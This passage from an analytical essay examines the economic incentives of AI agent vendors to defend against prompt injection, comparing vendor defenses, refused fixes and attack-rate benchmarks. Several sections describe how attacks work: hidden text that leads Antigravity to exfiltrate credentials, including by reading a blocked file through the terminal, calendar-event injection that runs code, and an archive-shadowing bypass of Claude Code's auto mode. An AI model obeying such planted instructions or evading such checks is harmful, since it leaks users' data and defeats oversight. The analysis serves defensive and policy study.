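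### When vendors share a model

Many agent vendors rent their model from another firm, so two companies decide how much to spend on protection. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that serves several competing firms. One of the examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

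1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Safety training reduces the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. If the provider trains on n examples and a firm adds k of its own, accidents cost the firm

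b / (k + n^ρ)^β

per unit of output. Here b sets the size of the accident costs and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples help less than the firm's own. Apart from ρ, this is the same kind of function as Gordon and Loeb's first family.

Each firm has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and adds whatever the provider's training doesn't supply. Competition raises this target because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so competing firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

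The effect can be large. Let m be the number of firms and γ the similarity of their products, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that a small cut in one firm's costs raises that firm's profit (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much as it raises the industry's. With five firms and γ = 0.8, this ratio is 3.7. If β is also 1, each firm's target is 1.9 times the level that would maximize industry profit.

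Firms that invest more than is best for the industry may still invest less than is best for society. Tsoy also uses a measure called market welfare, which adds what consumers gain from buying the products to the companies' profits. By this measure, firms invest too much only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, and otherwise they invest too little. The condition never holds with two firms, and with five it holds only if γ is above about 0.6. Adding competitors also reduces each firm's profits, which lowers its target.

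The provider has a different problem. Its training helps every firm, but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Together, the firms would pay for more training, but they bargain one at a time, after the provider has already invested. Suppose the two sides of each negotiation have equal bargaining power, firms pay a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms still add training of their own, the provider chooses a quarter of the best level of training. The firms make up the difference, so the products are just as safe, but five firms each pay for work the provider could have done once. If the firms add nothing, the provider's underinvestment makes the products less safe.

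### Does this model describe agents?

The provider in Tsoy's model resembles a company that trains its AI model to resist injection, and the firms resemble vendors that build agents on top of that AI model. But several assumptions make Tsoy's model more optimistic about agent vendors than the evidence supports.

Tsoy assumes that more safety training doesn't make the product less useful. This is a reasonable approximation for some training, although Hermon and colleagues found that one form made models ignore legitimate text. It fits isolation poorly, since CaMeL more than halved the share of harmless tasks that agents completed in Xu and colleagues' tests. The assumption amounts to setting r and u to zero. The vendor in the worked example would then pay only $2 to save $2.40, and would add the defense even if its share of the loss stayed the same.

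In the model, accident costs also fall smoothly with more data. That might be true of a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice by mistake, but not of an agent whose attackers look for whatever training missed. Tsoy limits the analysis to lower-impact errors that follow such smooth curves and excludes catastrophic risks. A single injection that works against thousands of mailboxes doesn't fit well within those limits.

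The main version of the model places all accident costs on the firms that deploy the AI. Tsoy shows that dividing the same liability between these firms and the provider would leave investment and profits unchanged, because the provider would recover its share through higher fees. But making the companies pay for harm that currently costs them nothing can increase investment, provided that training can prevent most of that harm.

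The most serious omission from market welfare is direct harm to consumers that none of the companies pays for, which Tsoy adds only in an appendix. The finding of excessive investment is fragile when this harm is counted. The same five firms invest too much by the market-welfare measure, but by the appendix formula they invest too little once the unpaid harm exceeds about 22% of their own accident costs, assuming that enough training could prevent all of the harm.

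When a vendor bears 15% of the loss, others bear 5.7 times as much as it does. If harm to third parties is treated in the same way as harm to consumers, the five firms would reach 24% of the best level of safety training by coordinating to maximize industry profit. Competition would nearly double their investment, but only to about 45% of the best level.

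## What have agent vendors chosen to do?

Most agent products include defenses that cost the vendor little and leave out those that would make the product less useful. We would expect this if vendors ignore part of the harm from attacks, but a vendor that counted everybody's losses would also start with the cheap defenses, so the pattern alone doesn't show that vendors do too little. The most informative cases are those where a vendor gave up something valuable for security, or left out a defense that would have cost it almost nothing.

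### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest protection for ChatGPT is Lockdown Mode, which it offered to enterprise, education and healthcare customers in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode blocks routes an injected instruction could use to send a user's data to an attacker. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research (which compiles reports from many web pages), file downloads and live connections to other services. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so an attacker can't remove them by manipulating the model.

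For most users, Lockdown Mode removes the agent instead of making it safer. A personal user could not use it to protect the inbox assistant, which needs a live connection to the mailbox. Administrators of managed business accounts can instead keep selected outside apps, and selected actions within them, available. The mode also doesn't prevent injection itself. The Decoder reports that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

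OpenAI leaves the mode off by default and considers it "not necessary for most users". It says in its help pages that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", but that the impact could grow. Willison (2026) infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined data thief. He seems to be right, but leaving the mode off could still be sensible if few users face such a thief.

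Suppose Lockdown Mode would prevent $500 of harm a year for each of 10,000 high-risk users and $2 for each of 990,000 others, while the features it removes are worth $100 a year to each user. (These figures are invented.) Turning it on for everyone would prevent about $7 million of harm a year, but users would lose $100 million worth of features. If only the high-risk users turned it on, it would prevent $5 million of harm, and they would lose $1 million worth of features.

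An optional defense works this well only if the right people turn it on. A landlord whose mailbox holds hundreds of tenants' bank statements might be one of the high-risk users. If $425 of the $500 of harm would fall on the tenants, landlords who turned the mode on would give up $100 of usefulness to avoid $75 of harm to themselves. The tenants would want the mode on, but they have no say. An employer can at least turn the mode on for its staff, and it has more reason to care about its clients' data.

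Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* notes that even free accounts can use the mode, and that users can turn it off for a single chat when they need the features it disables. Disabling those features did not remove every vulnerability. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that Check Point Research had found a way around the mode through ChatGPT's web page previews. OpenAI fixed the problem on its own servers.

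### Warnings and invisible checks

Most users keep the risky features, so OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to some of them in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex. For example, a developer who lets Codex use the internet sees an explanation of the risks and of when this access is appropriate. OpenAI concedes that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address these risks, and argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept them.

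A label costs OpenAI very little and doesn't stop any attacks, though it may persuade some developers to use the list of approved sites on the same settings screen. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that better security has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use, but its announcement gives no numerical threshold. Because OpenAI benefits when more people use the features, a published threshold would make its decision to remove a label more credible.

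Safe Url, by contrast, protects users who have never heard of it. It guards against theft through web addresses that contain private data, which the attacker can read in the website's logs even if the page never appears on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A separate crawler records public web addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anybody's conversations.
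2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that already existed in public is much less likely to contain this user's secrets.
4. If it isn't there, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

As an alternative to Safe Url, OpenAI considered allowing the agent to visit only well-known sites. It found that a trusted site may redirect the agent to an attacker's site, and that a strict list would produce so many false alarms that users would learn to click through them. Safe Url is therefore more precise and less annoying, but it protects only against leaks through the web address. Planted text on a public page can still mislead the agent.

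OpenAI made the disruptive Lockdown Mode optional and the unobtrusive Safe Url standard, which fits the predicted pattern very well. In March 2026, it predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a person, but added that "this is not always feasible or cost-effective depending on the application". The most natural reading is that running the smartest available model for every job would cost too much, though critics could easily read the remark as an admission that security is too expensive. OpenAI recommended giving an agent the same limits as a human employee in its position, such as a cap on refunds. That advice is sound, because a cap works even if the model is cheap and easy to fool. The remark about cost confirms that cost influences how well a product resists attacks, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI skips defenses worth having.

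### Anthropic changes its default

Anthropic replaced a defense that annoyed users with one they hardly notice. Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this "a safe default" that kept people from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview. It warned that the mode's classifier might slightly increase cost and delay, and recommended using the mode only in isolated environments.

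On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also stopped charging these plans and its Ultra plan for the classifier's tokens. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, which gave administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

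Anthropic reported that, at businesses that had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not have caused all of this increase, since keen users of agents were probably quicker to adopt it. More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. But even a much smaller gain would give Anthropic a strong commercial reason to make the change, because customers who can leave an agent working for hours get more out of their subscriptions.

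The defense probably increased Anthropic's revenue, which would make the lost revenue r negative in the previous section's model. A vendor should adopt such a defense even if it prevents no harm, so we can't infer from this decision how much Anthropic would sacrifice for security.

Anthropic took security seriously while making the change. Besides the tester study and the injection tests, it worked with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

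Some of the rules also make the agent less convenient. The classifier never approves certain transfers of code or passwords to outside destinations, even if the user requests them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also pays for the classifier's tokens, though this expense is probably small.

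Security and profit seem to have been aligned here. Customers were already avoiding permission prompts, and the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. For those engineers, a classifier is clearly safer than no checks. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company would have made the classifier the default if output had fallen by 25% instead.

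### Agents in browsers and in Windows

A browser agent could act in every account where the user is logged in, which makes caution more valuable. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the defenses that Google was building into Chrome's agent before its wider release. Microsoft (*Experimental Agentic Features*, 2025) and the browser maker Brave were more cautious about who could use their agents. Anthropic relied more on user confirmation in Claude for Chrome.

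| Product | What limits the damage | What users give up | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent in Chrome | A second model vets actions, and the agent can use only sites relevant to the task | Uninterrupted purchases, payments and messages | Protections on |
| Brave's AI browsing | The agent has a separate profile, and a second model checks its actions | Existing logins | Whole feature off |
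| Agents in Windows | The agent has its own account and workspace | Access to most personal folders | Whole feature off |
| Claude for Chrome | The agent asks before acting | Time and attention | Asking on, but users can turn it off |

Google's design includes a form of isolation in which a gating model that never processes web pages decides which sites the task requires. Suppose the agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a cart at an online grocer. If planted text on the recipe site tells the agent to open the user's bank site, the gating model should refuse because buying groceries doesn't require that site. The full design keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type.

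Google initially implemented only the second list. Parker explained that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks, and that Google would adjust them to reduce "unnecessary friction". Google still shipped part of a defense that can interfere with users' tasks, and did so by default in a product with an enormous number of users. This is some of the best evidence against the view that vendors adopt only defenses with no downside for them. The evidence would be stronger if Google had published how often the limits make tasks fail.

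Brave gave up more functionality by running its agent in a new browser profile that starts without any of the user's logins. A hijacked agent can't read the user's email through an existing session, but the agent also can't summarize the morning's email. Brave first released the feature in its test version and had added it to the ordinary version by May 2026, but users still had to turn it on through a setting for experimental features. To avoid prompt fatigue, Brave decided against asking permission for each site. Since Brave sells itself on privacy, it probably loses fewer customers by being cautious than a company that sells convenience would.

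Microsoft's agent features for Windows were also off by default, and only an administrator could enable them. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* reported that Microsoft advised people to do so only "if you understand the security implications". At first, enabling the setting gave agents access to six personal folders, such as Documents and Pictures. Microsoft later changed the preview so that Windows asks the user before granting access. Caution carries little commercial risk during a preview, when few customers depend on the feature. Microsoft's default will be more informative once agents are an ordinary part of Windows and rivals offer similar features that take fewer steps to use.

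Perplexity released Comet with much weaker protection. *Agentic Browser Security* describes how Comet passed text from web pages to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib, who worked for Brave, found the problem in July 2025 and reported it privately on July 25. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but it was incomplete. A second fix seemed to work on August 13, but after publishing their findings, Chaikin and Sahib discovered that the attack was still partly possible. Perplexity acted on the report, but it was repairing an agent that already had access to users' accounts. It could have withheld that access until the repair worked.

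Anthropic and OpenAI also released browser agents knowing that some attacks would succeed. When Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome, 11.2% of its test attacks still worked with the safeguards on, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The extension was still officially in beta in July 2026, although VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* had by then put its users at more than three million. Anthropic's reported attack rates have since fallen greatly, and experience with real users may have helped, but those early users took a greater risk than later ones.

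OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's passwords, and a "Watch mode" that requires confirmation of sensitive actions. Despite these measures, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that it was reasonable to doubt whether the tradeoff made sense for everyday users. If he is right, the best decision would have been to delay the product rather than rely on filtering or prompting.

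### Google's other agent

Google took far less care with Antigravity, a coding agent it released in November 2025, a few weeks before it described Chrome's defenses. The recommended settings let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack that uses instructions in one-point type in an online programming guide. The agent followed the instructions, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent both to an outside address.

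Two of Antigravity's protections failed. One setting blocked the agent's usual way of reading the password file, so the agent read it with a terminal command instead. Another restricted the agent's browser to approved sites, but the default list included a site where anyone can create an address and record whatever is sent to it.

Google knew about the general risk, because Antigravity warned new users about data theft. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported some of the specific weaknesses in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google later licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. After researchers began to complain, Google published a list of known issues and promised to work on fixes. Willison pointed out that reports of known issues did not qualify for a reward. By contrast,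 Google offered up to $20,000 for breaches of the Chrome agent's security boundaries.

Anderson's account of young markets fits the difference between Chrome and Antigravity better than a general indifference to security, which can't explain why two products from the same company differ. Chrome already had billions of users, who were unlikely to leave just because its agent asked before paying. Antigravity was a newcomer competing with several established coding agents, and frequent interruptions could have put developers off. Google may also have thought that developers could judge the warning for themselves.

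Rehberger suggests a less deliberate explanation, that the release caught Google's security team off guard. He thought the flaws were fairly simple to fix. Asking for approval before each use of an outside tool would have interrupted developers, so Google may have left that step out deliberately. Removing a data-collection site from the approved list would have had almost no downside, so its presence there looks like a mistake. According to CyberScoop, Google later fixed a flaw in Antigravity's stricter "Secure Mode" within eight weeks of receiving the report and paid the finder.

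### Flaws that vendors declined to fix

In October 2025, Google refused to change how Gemini handles invisible characters. The security company FireTail had shown that an attacker could use these characters to hide instructions in an email or calendar invitation that Gemini would process but the user would not see. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering". Android Authority interpreted this to mean that users were responsible for protecting themselves (*Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw*, 2025).

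This reply is unconvincing, because users can't be suspicious of text they can't see. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack, which suggests that a defense was practical, and removing invisible characters would barely affect honest users. DeepSeek and Grok also failed the test. But Google's refusal affected other products too. The following month, Rehberger found that Antigravity followed invisible instructions, and he warned that every application built on Gemini inherited the weakness. The vendor of each application would have to add its own filter, which is the kind of duplicated work that Tsoy's model predicts when a model provider does too little.

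Anthropic had a better argument in February 2026, when it declined to fix a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. These add-ons connect Claude to services such as a calendar and to tools that run commands on the user's computer. The security company LayerX planted instructions in a calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and "take care of it", Claude ran the attacker's code. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score and estimated that it could affect more than 10,000 users.

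Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic argued that a victim would have to install the extensions intentionally and allow them to run without prompts. LayerX's Roy Paz objected that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but their providers don't consider themselves responsible when someone abuses that access. He called for clearer rules about who must secure each part of the system.

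Anthropic is right that the user made a choice, but it was a harder choice than installing ordinary software. A calendar connection seems harmless, and someone may install a command tool for their own programming. Combining them is dangerous because anyone who can send an invitation may then be able to run code. But blocking the combination would also block a legitimate use. The user's request resembles the one to do whatever the accountant's email asks, and some people want an agent that can carry out tasks from their calendar. Agents could instead require approval by default before calendar text can lead to a command. This would preserve most of the usefulness, and users who understood the risk could turn it off.

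According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". In one, injected text revealed Copilot's standing instructions. In another, commands ran inside its sandbox, a sealed-off environment. If commands can't escape the sandbox, neither flaw necessarily exposes a customer's data. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reports that in May 2026 Microsoft fixed three critical flaws that could have disclosed sensitive information, and that customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft may simply have been reserving its effort for more harmful flaws.

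Slow repairs can be harder to justify than open refusals. In May 2026, Anthropic restricted other browser extensions to starting a fixed set of tasks in Claude for Chrome. The security company Manifold found that a rogue extension could still start one of these tasks by faking a user's click, and that Claude might then read the user's email or documents. This isn't indirect injection in the usual sense, since the attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, but the default setting mattered in the same way. In the normal mode, the user still had to approve the task, while in "Act without asking" mode it ran without approval (The Hacker News, 2026).

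Manifold reported the problem in May, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quotes Manifold's finding that the code was unchanged in July, eight releases later. Checking whether a click is genuine would take nothing away from honest users, so lost usefulness can't explain the delay. OffSeq's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious extensions trigger AI actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic was tracking the problem as part of a larger issue, so the company may have been preparing a broader fix.

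These disputes do not show how often vendors refuse to fix flaws, because refusals are more newsworthy than quick repairs and many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all repaired serious flaws in their agents.

### How to tell neglect from a sound tradeoff

In the previous section's example, the vendor omits isolation whenever it would prevent less than $40 of harm per user, although omitting it is right only below $7. Someone who sees that the product lacks isolation can infer only that the vendor expected it to prevent less than $40 of harm per user. To judge whether the omission was neglectful, they would also have to estimate the harm, the running cost and the lost usefulness.

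The best evidence would be vendors' internal records, which they rarely publish. Before a launch, a vendor may have tested how many tasks its agent completes with and without a defense, and estimated the losses from attacks. If the estimate included losses to the user's contacts and the defense still cost more than it saved, leaving it out was probably sound. If the estimate covered only refunds and lost subscriptions, the vendor ignored other people's losses. The records might also show whether the security staff objected and why somebody overruled them.

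Outsiders can still learn from how rivals handle the same weakness. Three rivals resisted invisible text, which makes Google's refusal look neglectful. None of the cases here includes a full-featured agent that protects a logged-in mailbox with strict isolation at little cost, so leaving out strict isolation is much weaker evidence of neglect. A weakness is also harder to excuse if somebody reported it to the vendor six months before launch than if researchers discovered it afterwards.

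Experiments with defaults could test whether users who turn on optional defenses need them more than users who don't. OpenAI could start a random sample of new accounts in Lockdown Mode, explain how to turn it off, and count how many people leave it on. If nearly everyone turned it off within a week, that would support OpenAI's view that most users don't want it. If half kept it, many users in the ordinary group would probably be unprotected only because the mode was off by default. Anthropic could have given auto mode to a random half of its customers before changing the default for all, then compared the two groups' output and the harm their agents did.

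Such experiments would measure what users are willing to give up for their own safety, but they would not determine what the landlord's tenants are owed, because the landlord might turn Lockdown Mode off on the first day without considering them.

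## Can buyers tell a well-defended agent from a weak one?

A short trial can make a weakly defended agent look better than a well-defended one. A consulting firm choosing between two inbox assistants will probably try each for a week. Both summarize the morning's mail and draft sensible replies, but only one isolates strangers' emails. Nobody attacks either assistant during the trial, so the firm sees no benefit from the isolation. It may well see the drawbacks, because the assistant with isolation can't simply do what the accountant's email asks.

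*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes this kind of market using second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars think the price is too low and keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

In Akerlof's example, trade stops altogether. The quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars with a quality below p will sell, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. A buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price however low or high it is set, so nobody buys.

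A vendor of agents is more likely to remove a defense than to withdraw its product. In the earlier worked example, isolation cost the vendor $6 per user per year, including lost revenue, and reduced the vendor's own losses by $2.40 and the buyer's by $8. If buyers believe that half of all assistants have isolation but can't tell which half, they will pay $4 extra for any assistant. A vendor that removes isolation still gets the $4, saves $6 and bears $2.40 more in losses, so it gains $3.60. Its rivals can do the same, and buyers eventually stop paying the extra $4.

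The vendor will keep isolation if buyers pay at least $3.60 more for an assistant that has it than for one that doesn't. That premium is less than half of what isolation is worth to them, so buyers don't need perfect information to keep the vendor from dropping it.

Unlike a used car's owner, who knows how well the car runs, an agent's vendor knows only which defenses it has installed and which attacks they have stopped so far. This makes the buyer's problem harder, because even an honest vendor can't say how its agent will do against an attack that nobody has invented yet.

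### Which vendors publish attack rates

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the long safety reports released with their new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time, compared with the 3.77% that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports for GPT-5.6 Sol.

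Buyers need to check which model a product uses. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as attacks on GPT-6 Astra. An advertisement for an assistant "powered by GPT-6" could refer to either model.

OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an attacker model it also used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says this training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, so a good score may partly reflect practice against the same attacker. In its fixed tests of jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk the model out of its safety rules), OpenAI reduced this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Buyers should look for the same precaution in injection tests.

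The Astra card also drops two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. This is sensible, but it makes long-term progress harder to follow.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt injection (Anthropic, 2026), as does the November card for Claude Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews (Mowshowitz, 2026). The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually informative because it broke down attack success rates by how the model was used, how many attempts were made, and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A buyer who had seen only the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of using the same model in a browser.

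Most of these figures describe models, not finished agents. A start-up that builds an inbox assistant on GPT-6 Astra can quote OpenAI's 99.79%, but that figure doesn't account for which tools the start-up included or when its assistant asks for confirmation. Anthropic's published rate for Claude in Chrome is more useful to buyers because it covers a product with its safeguards on.

Outsiders also test models from several companies. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from November 2026, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor adapted the attacks from real ones its researchers had discovered.

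| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |

Most differences among the top five are small compared with the margins of error, so GPT-6 Astra may not be safer than the two Claude models. The gap between any of these five and Grok 4.7 is too large to be chance. PromptArmor works on the risks of buying AI products and presents its attacks' high success rates as a strength of the benchmark, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work.

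Public contests are another source of evidence, and they are especially useful because contestants can change an attack that fails. OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test Astra on attacks from its injection arena. But companies can rebuild a contest's scenarios afterwards, as OpenAI did to test GPT-Red, so later scores may be weaker evidence than the original ones.

### The test that Anthropic commissioned

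The most direct comparison of two rival products is Trajectory Labs' July 2026 test of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), conducted for Anthropic. Anthropic had not seen any of the 72 scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if, in real use, it would have led to irreversible and potentially harmful actions, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

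Attacks succeeded far more often against Codex than against Claude. None succeeded against Claude in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without the classifier. With Auto-review, Codex's similar feature, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. In Codex's Full Access mode, which has no such check, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

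Anthropic paid for this test of its competitor and chose to publish the results. Anthropic wasn't shown the scenarios, so it couldn't prepare for them, but buyers can't know whether it would have published the results if Claude had lost.

Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. This could have favored either side. Attacks that fool one Claude model might work especially well on its successors, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist that kind of attack. Nobody tailored the attacks to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a determined attacker might exceed the measured success rates of 5.83% against Codex and zero against Claude.

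Both agents used simple browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Buyers therefore can't tell from the results which company's finished browser agent is safer. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may have been out of date when customers first read it. Anthropic disclosed all these limitations.

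An agent with a perfect score could still be fairly risky. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But each scenario was run ten times, and repeated runs of the same scenario add little independent evidence. Counting each of the 72 scenarios as one observation raises the limit to about 4%, which means that as many as one in 25 similar scenarios might contain an attack that works.

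Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a success rate depends on who chose the attacks and what else was protecting the model.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | OpenAI | 3.77% |
| Codex with Auto-review | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 5.83% |
| Codex with Full Access | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 19.03% |
| Office tasks in FrontierBreach | PromptArmor | 33.3% |

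The highest rate is nearly nine times the lowest, so no single rate can be treated as the risk of using the model. Comparing models within one test is more reliable. OpenAI and PromptArmor both found GPT-6 Astra much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test and only about four in PromptArmor's. PromptArmor also found Claude Opus 5 much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, as Trajectory Labs had, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's involvement explains the gap. But GPT-6 Astra and both Gemini 4 models did at least as well as Claude on PromptArmor's leaderboard, so these results don't show that Claude is the safest choice now.

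### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test measures how many attacks on a list get through, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a defense always stops 99 of 100 wordings of an attack but never stops the other, its attack success rate on a fixed test of those wordings is 1%. An attacker who can try all 100 will find the one that works and use it on everybody, so the rate in real use could approach 100%. A defense that stopped each wording 99% of the time would get the same test score, but the attacker would find no wording that always works.

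Researchers have often used tests that hide the difference between well-defended and weak agents. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks used automated searches for wordings that work. Yet papers on defenses relied mainly on attacks written by hand. Wang and colleagues warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

According to Willison, somebody at Anthropic tweeted after the Trajectory Labs result that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Within three weeks, Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time.

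In the attack Willison (2026) describes, the attacker gets Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run code that loads base64, a standard Python module. Loading base64 also loads another module, struct, and the archive contains a malicious file with that name, which runs in its place. Nothing in the command itself looks dangerous. In a few cases, Claude Code's auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the malicious code.

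The Trajectory Labs result could still be right, because Trajectory Labs used attacks it had developed against an older model, while Rehberger was looking for a weakness in one particular product. Trajectory Labs' result is more useful to a customer who worries mainly about mass-produced attacks, and Rehberger's is more useful to a bank that expects somebody to study its agent for weeks.

### Why a rate per attempt is not a yearly risk

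Buyers would like to know how likely an agent is to harm them in a year. This depends on how many planted instructions the agent will read, which no system card can predict. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra implies a 0.21% chance that an assistant obeys any one planted message. Over a year, the chance that it obeys at least one is about 10% if it reads one a week and 54% if it reads one a day.

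But attempts usually aren't independent. If a given wording either always works on a model or never does, sending it every day is no more effective than sending it once, and the yearly risk from daily attacks could be 0.21% instead of 54%. The Claude Opus 4.6 results lie between these extremes. At 17.8% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in 98% of cases. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, evidently because some targets were compromised quickly while others resisted many attempts.

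So a buyer can know both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts and still not know the yearly risk. Anthropic helps by reporting attack success rates after many attempts, which shows how much an attacker gains by persisting. Buyers also need to consider what a successful attack could do. A 1% yearly risk may be tolerable if the agent can only draft replies, but not if it can empty the firm's bank account.

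### Flaws that customers don't hear about

Instead of relying on tests, buyers could look at vendors' past serious flaws and how they handled them, but the public record is incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from all three companies and stole access keys. The agents worked with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs on software projects. Anthropic paid Guan $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

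An advisory matters most to customers who already have the product. Many developers "pin" a tool, meaning they keep using one version until they choose to change it. Guan told The Register, in a story that ThreatCluster reposted, that some users had certainly pinned a vulnerable version and might never find out. Security software often uses CVEs to warn companies about old versions, so without one, a company may get no warning.

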